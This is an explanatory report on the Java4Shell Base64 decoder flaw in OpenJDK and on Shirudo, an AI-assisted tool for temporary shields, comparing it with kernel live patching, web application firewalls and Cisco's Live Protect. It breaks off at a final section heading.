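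Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) is an error in the code that decodes Base64 in OpenJDK, the most popular version of Java. Base64 is a way of writing binary data as plain text, and programs use it for logins, file uploads and network messages. OpenJDK has an ordinary Java decoder, but on certain processors it switches to hand-written assembly that handles many characters at once.

The security company Calif found the flaw and disclosed it on 17 November 2026. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) explains that the assembly code miscalculates the length of its output for some malformed inputs. The code subtracts from a counter without checking for zero, so the counter becomes negative and the code writes 62 bytes past the end of the array. Java then rejects the input, but the neighbouring data may already be corrupt. CopyFail's decryption also failed only after the damage was done.

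The error affects only x86-64 processors with the AVX-512 VBMI feature, mainly Intel server chips from the Ice Lake generation on and AMD chips from Zen 4 on. Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) notes that the same program can therefore be safe on one machine and exploitable on another. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, reports in *Java4Shell Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2026) that fewer than about 5% of deployments on its hosted cloud service used a vulnerable processor.

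### The dispute over severity

Calif scores the flaw at 9.2 out of 10, or critical. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell virtual patch* (2026) reports that OpenJDK and Oracle give it 8.1, or high. The difference may not reflect any disagreement about the flaw, because Calif used version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and the others used version 3.1. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 8.1 if an attacker with no prior access could take full control of a system over the network but would find the attack hard to carry out. The same description can produce 9.2 under version 4.0.

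The main disagreement is about how much the difficulty of exploiting the flaw matters. In *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, Condon (2026), writing for the exploit-tracking company VulnCheck, rates it as "high drama, and comparatively low exploitability". VulnCheck's researchers found it trivial to crash a vulnerable server once they could get input to the decoder. Running their own code was much harder, because an attacker must also learn where things are in memory. The operating system randomizes those positions, and how to find them differs between applications.

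Calif agrees that no universal exploit exists, but it achieved code execution in eleven products with default settings. In six of them, including Jira, Jenkins and the login server Keycloak, the attacker needs no account. The other five, including Elasticsearch, require the attacker to log in. Elastic confirms this for Elasticsearch and says the account needs at least read access. Anyone who can reach the server can crash it without logging in.

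An exploit that needs "much work" may also take less time to write than it used to. Calif's Quang Luong, using AI, found the flaw in an hour and had a first working exploit two hours later, spending less than $200 on model use. Condon reports that VulnCheck had a full exploit ready for its own customers by the evening of 17 November. Both teams are specialists, but their speed suggests that a company couldn't count on the difficulty of writing an exploit to protect it for weeks.

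Attackers quickly began trying to exploit Java4Shell. Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported on 19 November that attempts were under way but that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Cisco says the first campaigns began within a day of disclosure, possibly earlier, according to KBY Technologies (2026), in *OpenAI and Cisco Release Shirudo, an Open-Source Tool for Temporary Linux Shields*.

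### The test

Zorz reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote a shield that added an input check to Java's Base64 decoder, and that Shirudo's makers attached it to a running Elasticsearch process. They tried the exploit only after attaching the shield, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026). The shield rejected the malicious input, and Elasticsearch kept running. OpenAI says this took no restart.

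Elasticsearch is one of the less alarming targets on Calif's list because an attacker needs an account to take it over, but that doesn't make the test technically easier. All eleven products share the code that contains the error, so a check in the decoder should also work for Jenkins or Keycloak if they run the same version of Java. Whether the team's exploit aimed to crash the server or control it also matters little, because both depend on the same overflow and the check happens before it.

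The check is useful only if it lets valid data through. A shield that rejected all Base64 would also have stopped the exploit and left Elasticsearch running, but it could have locked out users who log in with a password, because browsers and other programs usually send the password in Base64. Elasticsearch staying up therefore doesn't show that it still answered every legitimate request correctly. A convincing test would replay a large sample of real requests with and without the shield and compare the responses.

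### What kind of shield was it?

Bisi calls Shirudo's upatches for Java applications "Java agent upatches". A Java agent is a piece of software that runs inside a JVM and can change the code of the program there. (It has nothing to do with AI agents.) Bujon (2026), in *The Magic of OpenTelemetry*, describes one that adds monitoring to applications by intercepting their code as it loads and rewriting it. An agent can add an input check in the same way:

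1. The JVM starts the agent and gives it an interface for changing classes, the units into which Java programmers divide their code.
2. The agent requests the class that contains the decoder and receives its bytecode, the compiled form that the JVM runs. Java's bytecode is a different format from eBPF's.
3. The agent inserts instructions at the start of a method, Java's term for a function. They examine the input and raise an error if it is malformed.
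4. The JVM checks the new bytecode and uses it for every later call. Calls already in progress finish with the old version.

The Java4Shell error is in assembly code, which an agent cannot change. An agent can change Java methods, but changing the method that the assembly replaces would have no effect, because the JVM would still run the assembly. The check therefore has to go into the Java code that calls the decoder, so that malformed input never reaches the assembly.

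An eBPF program would have great difficulty doing this. Elasticsearch decodes Base64 inside its own process without calling the kernel, so no kernel hook runs then. The kernel handles the network data beforehand, but that data is often still encrypted. eBPF programs can also attach to functions in ordinary software, but only at a fixed position in a file on disk, and the JVM generates this decoder in memory.

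The shield in the test was therefore almost certainly a Java agent upatch. Some press coverage obscures this. KBY Technologies, for example, describes every shield as a small program inside the Linux kernel and then gives the Java test as its example. Java upatches may be a recent addition, since Fastabend and colleagues' October definition of an upatch doesn't mention them.

This limits how far the result applies to the rest of Shirudo. The eBPF verifier doesn't check Java code. The JVM's own verifier catches invalid bytecode but doesn't test whether a method ever finishes. If an AI-written check contained an endless loop, every request that reached it could hang. Bujon also says that agents can slow responses, use extra memory and cause conflicts in production. For shields in the kernel, the 30 verified mitigations from the developers' own trial are more relevant evidence than this test,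 though the developers published less detail about them.

### Did the process need preparation?

OpenAI and Zorz both say the team attached a shield while Elasticsearch was running. Bisi, summarizing the project's documentation, writes that JVMs with the right configuration load Java upatches at startup. If that is the only way to load them, adding a Java shield requires restarting the JVM, and Shirudo loses its main advantage for Java services.

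An administrator can name a Java agent in the options that start the JVM, or another program can connect to a running JVM and make it load one. The second method needs no restart, but some owners disable it because it lets outside software change a program. Java 21 and later versions print a warning when someone uses it, and Java's developers intend to disable it by default in a later release.

The two accounts are compatible if the team used this second method for the test and the documentation describes the normal one. They are also compatible if Elasticsearch had started with a small Shirudo agent that could accept new shields later. In that case the process did need preparation, and a company would have to restart each Java service once before the next flaw appeared. It is unclear from the accounts which of these happened. A company that wants to use Java shields should find out early,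 because adding the startup option after an attack had begun would require a restart.

### Two simpler remedies

By the time OpenAI and Cisco announced the test, owners of Java services had other ways to protect them. Fixed versions of Java were available, and a single startup option made the JVM stop using the faulty assembly and fall back on the ordinary decoder. Condon's post of 17 November, the day of disclosure, already listed this option, and VulnCheck had confirmed that it stopped the overflow on Java 17, 21 and 25. Elastic recommended it the next day. The three remedies compare as follows:

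| Remedy | What happens to the faulty code | Restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirudo's input check | Stays in use behind the check | None in the test | The check may miss an attack or reject valid data |
| Java option | The JVM stops using it | One for each server | Base64 decoding becomes slower |
| Fixed version of Java | The fix removes the error | One for each server | The new version may cause other problems |

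The option gives more reliable protection than the shield. It disables the faulty code, so it works against every input that triggers the error. A shield has to recognize each of those inputs, and Calif notes that the triggering input varies between versions of Java. A shield written for one version could miss the attack on another.

The slower decoding probably matters little for most services. Calif argues that few applications gain much from the fast decoder. The shield has an advantage for a service that decodes enormous amounts of data, because valid input still goes through the fast code.

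The shield's main benefit is avoiding a restart, and how much that helps depends on the service. Elasticsearch usually runs as a cluster of several servers, or nodes, that hold copies of each other's data. Administrators can restart them one at a time, which Elastic says avoids downtime. Restarting 30 nodes at ten minutes each would take five hours, so the shield would prevent five hours of exposure and save some routine work. It would be more useful for a service that runs on a single machine and can't be restarted until the weekend.

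Installing the fixed version took longer for many Elasticsearch users because Elasticsearch comes with its own copy of Java. On 18 November, Elastic was still preparing releases with the corrected copy. Users could supply a fixed Java themselves, unless they ran Elasticsearch in Docker, a common system for packaging software in containers. Shirudo is meant for patch gaps like this, but the Java option already protected users during this one.

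Java4Shell is unusual because the flaw is in an optional part that administrators can switch off with one line and almost no loss of function. The case for a shield would have been stronger if the flaw had been in the ordinary Java decoder, with no alternative to fall back on. Shields might also reduce restarts by holding off attacks until a company can install several Java updates at once. Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026) counts four updates to the Java runtime in 29 days.

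### How much one success proves

Zorz notes that the makers ran the test and set its conditions. They reported only one flaw and one service. If Codex could write a working shield for only half of all Java flaws, a single test would still succeed half the time, and the makers would naturally choose a success for their launch. KBY Technologies adds that the demonstration doesn't show how often generated shields would be correct, how much they would slow a busy server or how they would behave across a company's mixed systems.

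Java4Shell was also a favourable case for an AI agent. Calif had published a detailed explanation of the error, the faulty code was in one known place, and checking the input was enough to avoid it. Many flaws involve several steps that are harmless on their own, such as releasing a piece of memory and using it again later. A check at the start of one method wouldn't stop those. The result also doesn't carry over to server software in C, because it has no JVM that can replace a method while the program runs.

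MoveTheNeedle.news notes that the published account doesn't say how long it took to get from the first vulnerability data to a shield ready for review, which is the most important missing figure. If the team started when Calif disclosed the flaw, the process took at most six days. It could have taken an hour, or the team could have started earlier, since some parties knew of the flaw in confidence before 17 November. Administrators had the Java option on the day of disclosure, so a shield for this flaw would have protected people sooner only if it had been tested, approved and running within hours.

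## How does Shirudo differ from kernel live patching?

The two simpler remedies for Java4Shell both required a restart. Since 2008, kernel live patching has let owners fix flaws in the Linux kernel without one. Shirudo's developers borrow the term, and Fastabend and colleagues subtitle their slides "BPF live-patching infra for the agentic era". But their eBPF shields work differently, because they block a dangerous operation and leave the faulty function unchanged.

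### How a live patch works

A live patch is a kernel module that contains new versions of the functions it fixes. Programmers usually copy each function from the kernel's source code and change only the faulty lines. The Linux kernel documentation describes what happens when the module loads:

1. The kernel looks up each old function by name. If it can't find one, it rejects the whole patch, unless the function belongs to a module that hasn't loaded yet. In that case it patches the function when the module arrives.
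2. It redirects calls. The compiler leaves a fixed spot near the start of most kernel functions, where the kernel's tracing system, ftrace, can insert a call to other code. A live patch uses this spot to send execution to the new function before the old one has touched its arguments.
3. It switches tasks (running threads) to the new functions one at a time, each when it is safe to do so.
4. The transition ends when every task has switched, usually within a few seconds.

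The old function stays in memory, so the new one can be any size. Overwriting a function in place works only if the new version is no larger than the old, according to slides from SCALE (2022), a Linux conference in California.

Kernel developers call the rules for the third step the consistency model. It matters when a fix changes several functions that depend on each other. Suppose function A takes a lock and then calls function B, and the fix moves the locking into B. A task that ran the old A and then the new B would try to take the lock twice and wait forever for itself to release it. A task that ran the new A and then the old B would never take the lock. Each task therefore has to use either all the old versions or all the new ones.

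The kernel finds a safe moment to switch each sleeping task by inspecting its stack, which records the function calls the task hasn't finished. If no affected function is on the stack, the kernel switches the task immediately. Most tasks switch this way on the first try. Others switch when they return from the kernel to their own code, and the kernel prompts the remaining tasks to switch every 15 seconds. A task that sleeps inside an affected function can hold up the transition indefinitely, and the kernel allows only one transition at a time. An administrator can force the switch, but the documentation advises planning a reboot afterwards and applying no more live patches until then.

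An eBPF shield needs no transition because it doesn't replace any kernel code. It takes effect the next time a task reaches the hook, but an attacker's task may already be past it. Cloudflare's shield against CopyFail blocked attempts to bind AF_ALG sockets, so it couldn't stop an attacker from using a socket bound before the shield loaded. A live patch would have covered that case, because the attacker's next request would have run the corrected decryption code.

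### Changes to data

Replacing code is easier than changing the data that the code works on. Suppose the kernel keeps a 64-byte record for each network connection, and a fix adds an eight-byte counter to the end. The running kernel already holds thousands of the shorter records, possibly packed side by side. If the new function tried to use the counter in an old record, it might read or overwrite the start of the next one. Functions outside the patch would also keep creating records without the counter.

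Live patches can get around this with shadow variables. The new function leaves the record as it is and stores the counter in a separate table, keyed by the record's address. To read the counter, the function looks up that address, and if there is no entry, it must treat the record as an old one. Each lookup takes time, and Petr Mladek, a co-maintainer of Linux live patching, warns in the discussion of *samples/livepatch* that shadow variables may not suit code that runs very often.

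A fix that changes a record's initial contents only affects records created after the patch, so somebody has to write extra code to find and correct the existing ones.

A shield avoids both problems because it doesn't change the kernel's data structures. If it needs to store information about a connection, it can use a map.

Each new live patch also has to work with earlier ones. A distributor can therefore make each patch cumulative, so that it contains all the previous fixes and replaces the earlier patches. This leaves one combination to test instead of many, but withdrawing a single fix then requires another cumulative patch. With Shirudo, the operator can withdraw one shield and leave the rest in place.

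### From Ksplice to today's services

Ksplice, the first live patching system for Linux, began as research by Jeff Arnold at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It stopped the whole machine for about 0.7 milliseconds, checked that no thread was inside a function it was about to replace, and inserted a jump to the new version. If one was, Ksplice tried again later. According to Linux Foundation (2024) training slides, MIT students founded a company to develop Ksplice in 2009, Oracle bought the company in 2011, and the code is now closed.

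Two open-source live patching systems appeared in 2014. SUSE's kGraft switched tasks to the patched code one by one, while Red Hat's kpatch checked the tasks' stacks before patching. Linux gained a common live patching framework in 2015, and the framework's consistency model later combined the two approaches.

Red Hat, SUSE, Oracle, Amazon and Ubuntu's maker, Canonical, all supply live patches for their distributions, and TuxCare's KernelCare covers several distributions. These services aren't meant to fix every vulnerability. Red Hat's *What is Linux kernel live patching?* describes the method as a way to apply "critical and important" security patches, so fixes for most kernel CVEs wait until the next reboot. Canonical includes Livepatch in its Ubuntu Pro subscription. Oracle's Ksplice is free for Ubuntu desktops, and Oracle Linux users can try it free for 30 days.

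### The Ksplice test

In *Ksplice* (2009), Arnold and Kaashoek tested how many real security fixes could become live patches. They collected all 64 documented Linux vulnerabilities from May 2005 to May 2008 that affected ordinary 32-bit PCs and could do more than crash or block a system. About two-thirds let an attacker gain privileges, and the rest leaked information.

For each vulnerability, Ksplice compiled the kernel with and without the official fix, compared the two builds, and extracted the functions that had changed. The researchers counted an update as a success if it applied cleanly and the kernel then ran a stress test without visible problems. Where they could find a working exploit, it also had to fail after the update. They name four vulnerabilities for which they checked this.

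Ksplice could apply all 64 fixes, 56 of them (88%) without any new code. Of the other eight, seven changed how the kernel sets up a data structure, and one added a field to a data structure, for which the researchers used an early form of shadow variable. These eight needed between 1 and 48 lines of extra code each, about 17 on average.

The success rate was high partly because security fixes tend to be small. Of the 64, 35 changed five lines or fewer. This is still encouraging for live patching, although the kernel has changed a great deal since 2008. But the test started with finished fixes, so it doesn't show how soon after disclosure a live patch could have reached anyone. It also covered only about one serious vulnerability every 17 days, far fewer than a distributor has to assess today.

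Nothing comparable exists for shields, because Shirudo's developers didn't report how many mitigations they had attempted.

### Repairing the flaw or blocking the way to it

A correct live patch removes the bug from the running code, so it should stop every exploit for that bug, and legitimate programs can keep using the feature. A shield may miss a variant of the exploit or block legitimate use, but its author can start writing it before the fix is finished.

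Live patches are also harder to produce. Levin (2026), in *killswitch*, a discussion on the kernel developers' mailing list, writes that somebody has to write the fix, build it for the exact kernel, sign it and get it onto every machine. A distributor has to build it for hundreds of combinations of kernel version, processor type and configuration. Secure boot restricts the code a machine will run in its kernel, so most users can't make their own live patches and depend on their vendor.

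Companies that build their own kernels have the same trouble. Leitao (2026), who works on these problems at Meta, replied that a large fleet commonly runs hundreds of kernel versions. Engineers must prepare and review a live patch for each version, then watch it on some machines before installing it on the rest. According to Leitao, a new kernel is the safest remedy, a live patch is a complete fix without downtime, and a quick block is a stopgap until one of the others is ready. Shirudo's shields serve as this kind of stopgap.

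AI agents could speed up live patching too. An agent that can write a shield in minutes can probably also turn a finished fix into a live patch, and could do this for a hundred kernel versions in parallel. If so, part of Shirudo's speed comes from the agents rather than eBPF. But somebody still has to check the result. The guide for kpatch authors says there is "no substitute for human analysis" and that a kernel expert should examine each patch.

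The verifier automatically checks shields but not live patches. A live patch is ordinary kernel code, so a bad pointer in it can crash the machine or corrupt its memory. Song Liu, a kernel developer whom Levin quotes in a reply, says the only guardrails are those for any kernel module, which mainly check who signed it. Even loading a sound live patch can cause trouble. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Kernel Live Patching (KLP) at Scale* describes how the search for function names kept a processor so busy that a kernel thread for urgent background work couldn't run. The engineers fixed this in the kernel and sent out the fix as a live patch.

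A shield can pass the verifier and still be less safe than a live patch, because the verifier doesn't check whether refusing an operation does harm. A live patch that adds a single length check may well be less disruptive than a shield that disables a whole feature. Michal Hocko, another kernel developer, argued in the exchange with Leitao that live patching is much safer than switching off functions because it handles details such as consistency.

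Hocko was objecting to the killswitch, which Levin proposed in May 2026 as a faster option. An administrator names a kernel function and a return value, and until the next reboot the function returns that value on every call without running. The killswitch needs no compiler or signed package, but it blocks legitimate use along with attacks and doesn't check whether the function's callers can handle the forced return value.

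Borkmann (2026), one of Shirudo's developers, objected to the killswitch because choosing the wrong function could cause "worse bugs than the one being mitigated" or even disable the kernel's permission checks. Borkmann would rather extend the list of functions that eBPF programs may safely skip. This would keep a safeguard that the killswitch lacks, but someone must add a function to the list before a shield can use it. In an emergency, a killswitch might therefore mitigate a flaw that Shirudo can't.

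Hocko suggested a tool to automatically generate live patches that return early from a function. Such a patch would act as a shield by blocking the faulty code without repairing it, and would benefit from live patching's consistency model. Levin had already conceded that a live patch could do this, but said somebody would still have to build, sign and ship one for each kernel.

Kernel live patches also don't fix flaws in ordinary programs, such as Java4Shell. Borkmann and Fastabend intend Shirudo to cover those flaws as well as ones in the kernel. Some vendors patch running programs with separate tools. SUSE's clang-extract, which extracts the code a live patch has to change, started as a tool for programs outside the kernel, according to the Linux Foundation.

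### Limits they share

Inlining causes problems for both methods. If the compiler has copied a faulty function into five callers, redirecting calls away from the original leaves those five copies in use, so a live patch has to replace all five callers as well. In the Ksplice test, 20 of the 64 fixes changed a function that the compiler had inlined somewhere, although programmers had asked for inlining in only four cases. Ksplice found the copies by comparing compiled code. Inlined or missing functions also caused some of the failures in Shirudo's trial.

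Live patches depend on the exact kernel build, because they contain compiled code that refers to other parts of that kernel. SCALE's slides advise using the same compiler and options as the original build. Ksplice compared the running code with its own compiled copy and abandoned the update if they differed unexpectedly. Shirudo's programs that attach at an offset depend just as closely on the build, but a shield at an LSM hook often works on many builds. A company with ten kernel builds could therefore need one shield instead of ten live patches.

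The largest cause of failure in Shirudo's trial was modules that hadn't loaded, which is mainly a problem for eBPF. A live patch can be installed before a module loads and fix it when it does, which a kprobe can't do. This gives live patching a clear advantage against a flaw like CopyFail, where the attack itself can load the faulty module.

The two methods can also conflict. Once a live patch has redirected a function, the kernel ignores kprobes inside the old version. When the documentation was written, developers were still working on a warning for this. Suppose a detector watches for flaw X in the middle of a function, and a live patch then replaces that function to fix flaw Y. The new version may still contain flaw X, but the detector can no longer detect it. A company that uses both methods should rerun its reproducers after each live patch.

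### Which remedy could have come first for CopyFail?

On 30 April 2026, the day after CopyFail became public, Canonical released packages that disabled the faulty module, according to Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). Cloudflare finished rolling out its eBPF shield that evening.

Live patches followed, but their dates are less certain. An Ubuntu security notice lists Livepatch versions that fix CopyFail on releases from 18.04 to 24.04, and CloudLinux announced KernelCare patches, but neither announcement shows a date. The best evidence of timing is Private DevOps' guide *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, which was online by 3 May and reports that kpatch, Canonical Livepatch and Ksplice all had patches. The guide is a secondary source, so the date for live patches below is an estimate.

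| Remedy | When it could have been in place | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the module | 29 or 30 April | Cloudflare's attempt, which it undid, and Canonical's packages |
| Shield written by an AI agent | Morning of 30 April | Optimistic estimate: one hour to write, a night to survey use and roll out |
| Shield written by engineers | Evening of 30 April | Cloudflare's rollout |
| Distributor's live patch | By 3 May, perhaps sooner | Estimate from Private DevOps |
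| Reboot into a fixed kernel | Soon after 30 April for the first servers, about 28 May for the last | Estimate, assuming a four-week cycle |

On these dates, a shield could have protected machines up to about three days before a live patch. Two exploits were already public, but an attacker had to be able to run code on the machine, so those days mattered more on servers where strangers could run programs than on machines with only trusted users. Live patching customers, however, got a complete repair without having to design anything. Neither remedy would have undone an earlier attack, because the altered copy of a file could stay in the page cache.

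CopyFail was a favourable case for live patching because Linux's developers had fixed the flaw in the newest kernel a month before it became public, so distributors had a correct fix to work from on the first day. If the exploit had come out before the fix, live patches would have had to wait for the fix, and the shield's lead could have been much longer. A distributor's live patch usually doesn't work on kernels that owners build themselves, so those owners have to choose between making their own live patch and writing a shield.

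A company could also use the remedies in sequence, loading a shield on the first day, installing the live patch once it has arrived and passed its tests, then withdrawing the shield and rebooting at the next maintenance window. Private DevOps recommends a reboot even for owners who have a live patch.

### Combining BPF and live patches

For years, an eBPF program and a live patch often couldn't use the same function. Both needed ftrace to redirect it, according to slides from LSF/MM/BPF (2022), a summit for kernel developers. In *ftrace*, Liu (2022) proposed changes that let them share a function. Liu's later fixes, from October 2025, are now in the kernel's BPF code. Starovoitov, who merged them, notes that they include tests for both cases they repair. Oracle has removed a similar conflict from Ksplice, which used to switch off tracing for every function it patched.

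Other proposals use a live patch to create a hook where the kernel has none. The sample from Meta, which Liu posted in April 2026, does this for a single function. Shao (2026), in *livepatch*, proposes letting eBPF programs override the result of any function that a live patch has supplied. A company could then install the hook once and change the program attached to it as often as it liked, for instance to treat one customer's containers differently from another's.

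A live patch could let Shirudo refuse an operation much closer to the flaw. For example, it might add a hook just before CopyFail's four-byte write, where a shield could refuse only the writes that overrun. But the company would again have to build a module for each kernel, and if it already has the fix, it might as well put that in the module instead. Combining the two makes more sense when a company installs the hooks in advance, or when somebody has located a flaw but not yet repaired it.

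Cumulative live patches complicate the plan because the eBPF program gets detached when a new patch replaces the one containing its hook, and then has to be reattached. Shao's employer handles this with a script that stops the affected traffic, loads the new live patch, reattaches the program and restarts the traffic. This wouldn't suit a shield, because the flaw would be exposed until the program was reattached unless the traffic was stopped too. Shao therefore proposed a type of live patch that stays in place when others change.

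The live patching maintainers were wary of Liu's sample. Miroslav Benes wrote that it "does not make me comfortable", and Mladek asked whether an eBPF program is much easier to write or update than a live patch. Liu accepted that the combination was complicated and could be more dangerous, and said Meta had no plans to use it in production. Shao has since reworked the proposal so that a new live patch replaces only the patches in its own set, but several design decisions were still open when kernel developers met to discuss it in October 2026.

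## How does Shirudo differ from virtual patching?

Live patching repairs the faulty code in memory, whereas virtual patching leaves the code alone and blocks attacks on it. The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, defines a virtual patch as a layer that enforces a security policy to prevent and report attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. Shirudo's shields fit that definition, since most of them leave the flaw in place. An older paper hosted by the Black Hat security conference, *WAF Virtual Patching Challenge*, describes a virtual patch as a policy for an intermediary device that sits between the attacker and the target. Shirudo's shields don't fit that description because they run on the target itself.

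### Where virtual patches run

Vendors of intrusion prevention systems coined the term "virtual patching", according to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*. Such a system compares the traffic on a network link with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. One device can protect every machine behind it, whatever operating system they run, but it has to decode each protocol those machines use. Bitdefender's *Virtual Patching is What, exactly?* compares searching for an exploit without good decoding to looking for deeper meaning in a book whose language you can't read. If the traffic is encrypted and the device has no key, it can check little more than addresses and packet sizes.

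Today, virtual patching mostly refers to web application firewalls (WAFs). A WAF usually receives web requests on the application's behalf, decrypts them, splits them into addresses, headers and parameters, and forwards those that pass its rules. Some WAFs, such as the open-source ModSecurity, can also run as a plugin in the web server. A WAF can parse a web request but has no information about what the application will do with the values in it.

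More recently, virtual patching has spread to runtime application self-protection (RASP), according to the trade magazine SecurityInfoWatch. RASP software runs inside the application, often as a Java agent, and can check a value just before the program uses it. But someone has to install it in every application, and each programming language needs its own version. The shield in the Java4Shell test was similar to RASP.

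OWASP's example of a WAF rule involves a shopping plugin for WordPress. The plugin puts a request value named reqID into a database query without checking it, so an attacker can add text to the query, which is called SQL injection. A quick rule rejects any reqID that contains a quotation mark, because the published exploit contains one. A better rule accepts only digits, since a legitimate reqID is always a number. OWASP warns that attackers can evade the first type of rule more easily, but rules that specify all valid input are hard to maintain on a large, changing site. It recommends running new rules in a log-only mode first, much as Shirudo's operators can observe before they enforce.

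OWASP accepts imperfect rules, arguing that halving the exposure in ten minutes is better than removing it in 48 hours. If attacks arrive at a steady rate and the rule stops half of them, about 24 hours' worth of attacks get through during those 48 hours. This assumes that blocked attackers give up, but one who rewrites the request and tries again may be delayed only a few minutes.

### Log4Shell

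Log4Shell showed how much that matters. In December 2021, security teams learned of this flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write logs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the US Cyber Safety Review Board later found evidence that someone had tried the attack on a small scale days earlier. Once they knew of the flaw, companies had to work out which of their products contained the library before they could update them.

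Log4j treated certain expressions in the text it logged as instructions. One of them could make a program using Log4j load and run code from a server the attacker chose. Attackers could put the expression almost anywhere, such as in a user name or a search term, because programs routinely log such text.

WAF vendors released rules within hours, and these protected many sites whose owners were still looking for their copies of Log4j. Attackers soon rewrote their requests so that the text no longer matched, and did so again when vendors extended the rules. Log4j's expressions could contain other expressions, which it evaluated first, so the same instruction could be written in countless ways. To recognize them all, a filter would have had to evaluate expressions exactly as Log4j did. Rejecting anything that looked like an expression would have blocked more harmless requests.

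Every spelling of the attacker's instruction led to the same function call, which looked up an object on another server. A check at that call would have worked regardless of the spelling. If Shirudo had existed, a Java upatch might have made the call fail. An eBPF shield could have blocked the outgoing network connection instead, but less precisely. The kernel can identify the program making a connection and its destination, but not its purpose, and many Java programs contact other servers for good reasons, such as checking a password. The shield would have needed a list of permitted destinations for each service.

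A check on execution is much harder to evade by rewording the attack than a rule that matches text, because the rule relies on a prediction of what the program will do with the text. But the check acts later, when the malicious input is already inside the program, and it only works if there is a suitable place to intervene before the damage. For CopyFail's four-byte write, eBPF had no such place right next to the flaw.

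### A firewall for the kernel?

Bisi says the intuitive analogy for Shirudo is "a kind of WAF for the Linux kernel", but that it is useful only if people stay precise, because Shirudo doesn't filter web requests at the edge of a network.

People use Shirudo and virtual patching in similar ways. Owners need to install both before an emergency. OWASP advises them to have a WAF ready even if they don't normally use one, because the middle of an attack is a bad time to ask for permission to install new software. A virtual patching rule or a shield can also be too narrow. OWASP warns against blocking only the exact attack in a security report, and an AI agent makes the same mistake if it writes a shield that blocks only its own reproducer.

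Shirudo's shields are less like virtual patches in what they inspect. A web application firewall (WAF) handles one kind of input, the web request, whose format is public and changes slowly. The kernel has thousands of functions, each with its own data, so the author of a shield has to study the code around each flaw. A shield is also a new program, while a WAF rule is usually a few lines of data for an engine that thousands of other customers use. If a WAF rule is wrong, some web requests fail, but a faulty shield can disrupt anything on the machine that depends on the kernel operation it blocks.

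A WAF that decrypts traffic can read more of a web request than an eBPF shield, which often has only encrypted bytes to work with, as with Java4Shell. The shield can instead intervene after the application has processed the request, when it makes a system call, such as one to open a file or start another program. A Java upatch can check a request after the application has decrypted and parsed it, so it needs neither a key nor its own decoder.

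In the shopping plugin, for example, an attack makes the application send an altered query to its database. At the kernel level, this query looks like any other, so an eBPF shield would have no good basis for blocking it. The WAF rule that accepts only digits would stop the attack completely. OWASP considers virtual patching ideal for injection flaws like this one but says it may be inadequate for other types.

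The CopyFail attack, by contrast, consists of system calls that never cross the network, so no WAF or intrusion prevention device can inspect them. Protection against such attacks is Shirudo's clearest advantage over ordinary virtual patching, and it matters most on machines where many people or customers run their own code.

A company could use either Shirudo or virtual patching for some flaws. CrowdSec, for example, published a virtual patch for Java4Shell, the flaw used in Shirudo's launch test. A network filter has to find the Base64 text before it can tell whether the text is malformed, and the text may be almost anywhere in the request. A check in front of the decoder receives the text every time.

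### Cisco's Live Protect

Cisco already sells shields that run inside the machine. Live Protect, which is based on Tetragon, covers some of its Nexus data centre switches, which run the Linux-based operating system NX-OS. In *Isovalent + Cisco Live Protect*, Colvin (2025) writes that owners often put off upgrading their switches, and cites Verizon's 2024 finding that organizations took about 55 days after patches came out to fix half of their critical vulnerabilities.

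Cisco writes these shields for its customers. According to a June 2026 blog post by Tom Gillis, who heads Cisco's infrastructure and security business, the company's Talos researchers study how an exploit works and create a shield, which Cisco engineers then test. An outside company, Armadin, checks whether the shield blocks exploits. The switch's owner can run the shield in monitoring-only or enforcing mode, and it retires automatically once the switch is patched.

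Gillis argues that a shield that stops one process from accessing one file, for example, should cause very few false alarms, because that process should never touch that file. This is plausible for a switch, where Cisco supplies most of the software and knows what each process does. The operator of a general-purpose server often doesn't know this, which is why Cloudflare had to find out who was using AF_ALG before it could block it. Good results from Live Protect would therefore be only partial evidence for Shirudo.

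Two of Cisco's security advisories show what the shields add to existing remedies. Cisco (2026) published one on 2 September for a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Some Nexus 9000 switches left two network ports open, and anyone who could reach those ports could run code as root. Cisco offered both a shield and a network filter that drops all traffic to those ports on the switch. Because the filter didn't have to recognize malicious text, rewording the attack wouldn't get past it. The filter may also have been available to more owners than the shield, since two of the ten affected models, the 9804 and 9808, aren't on the list of supported platforms in Cisco's *Mitigate Data Center Networking Security without Disruption in Real Time Solution Overview* (2026). That overview dates from February, though, and Cisco may have added them since.

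The other flaw, which Cisco (2026) disclosed on 7 October, also scored 9.8. It was in NX-API, an interface that lets other software manage a switch through web requests. An attacker could take over the switch with a single malformed request. NX-API is off by default on Nexus switches, so many owners weren't exposed. Cisco listed no workaround, so the only remedies it offered those who relied on NX-API were a shield and the upgrade.

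In both cases, Cisco announced the shield together with the finished software update. The shields let owners postpone an upgrade, but these advisories don't show that Cisco can deliver a shield before it has a fix. Doing that would be harder, and it matters for Shirudo too.

It is difficult to tell how many flaws Live Protect covers. eSecurity Planet's *Five Critical Cisco Nexus Flaws Could Grant Root Access* (2026) appeared the day after the NX-API advisory, and the existence of a shield for NX-API doesn't show whether the other flaws have one. Cisco states on its product page, *Live Protect*, that the product isn't a universal solution and that whether a shield is available depends on the flaw, the device and the software version. According to the February overview, Live Protect supports only certain Nexus models, some of which need at least 24 GB of memory. Gillis wrote in June that Cisco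 planned to extend it to routers, wireless controllers and other products.

There is even less evidence of use. Network World's *Cisco details Live Protect's real-time threat mitigation capabilities* quotes World Wide Technology, a technology provider, which called Live Protect "genuinely exciting" when it became generally available for the Nexus 9000 series in mid-2026. Cisco's announcements don't give customer numbers or describe a real attack that a shield stopped. Gillis says shields have a negligible effect on performance and refers to a demonstration on a running switch, but the post includes no measurements.

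### When a network filter is better

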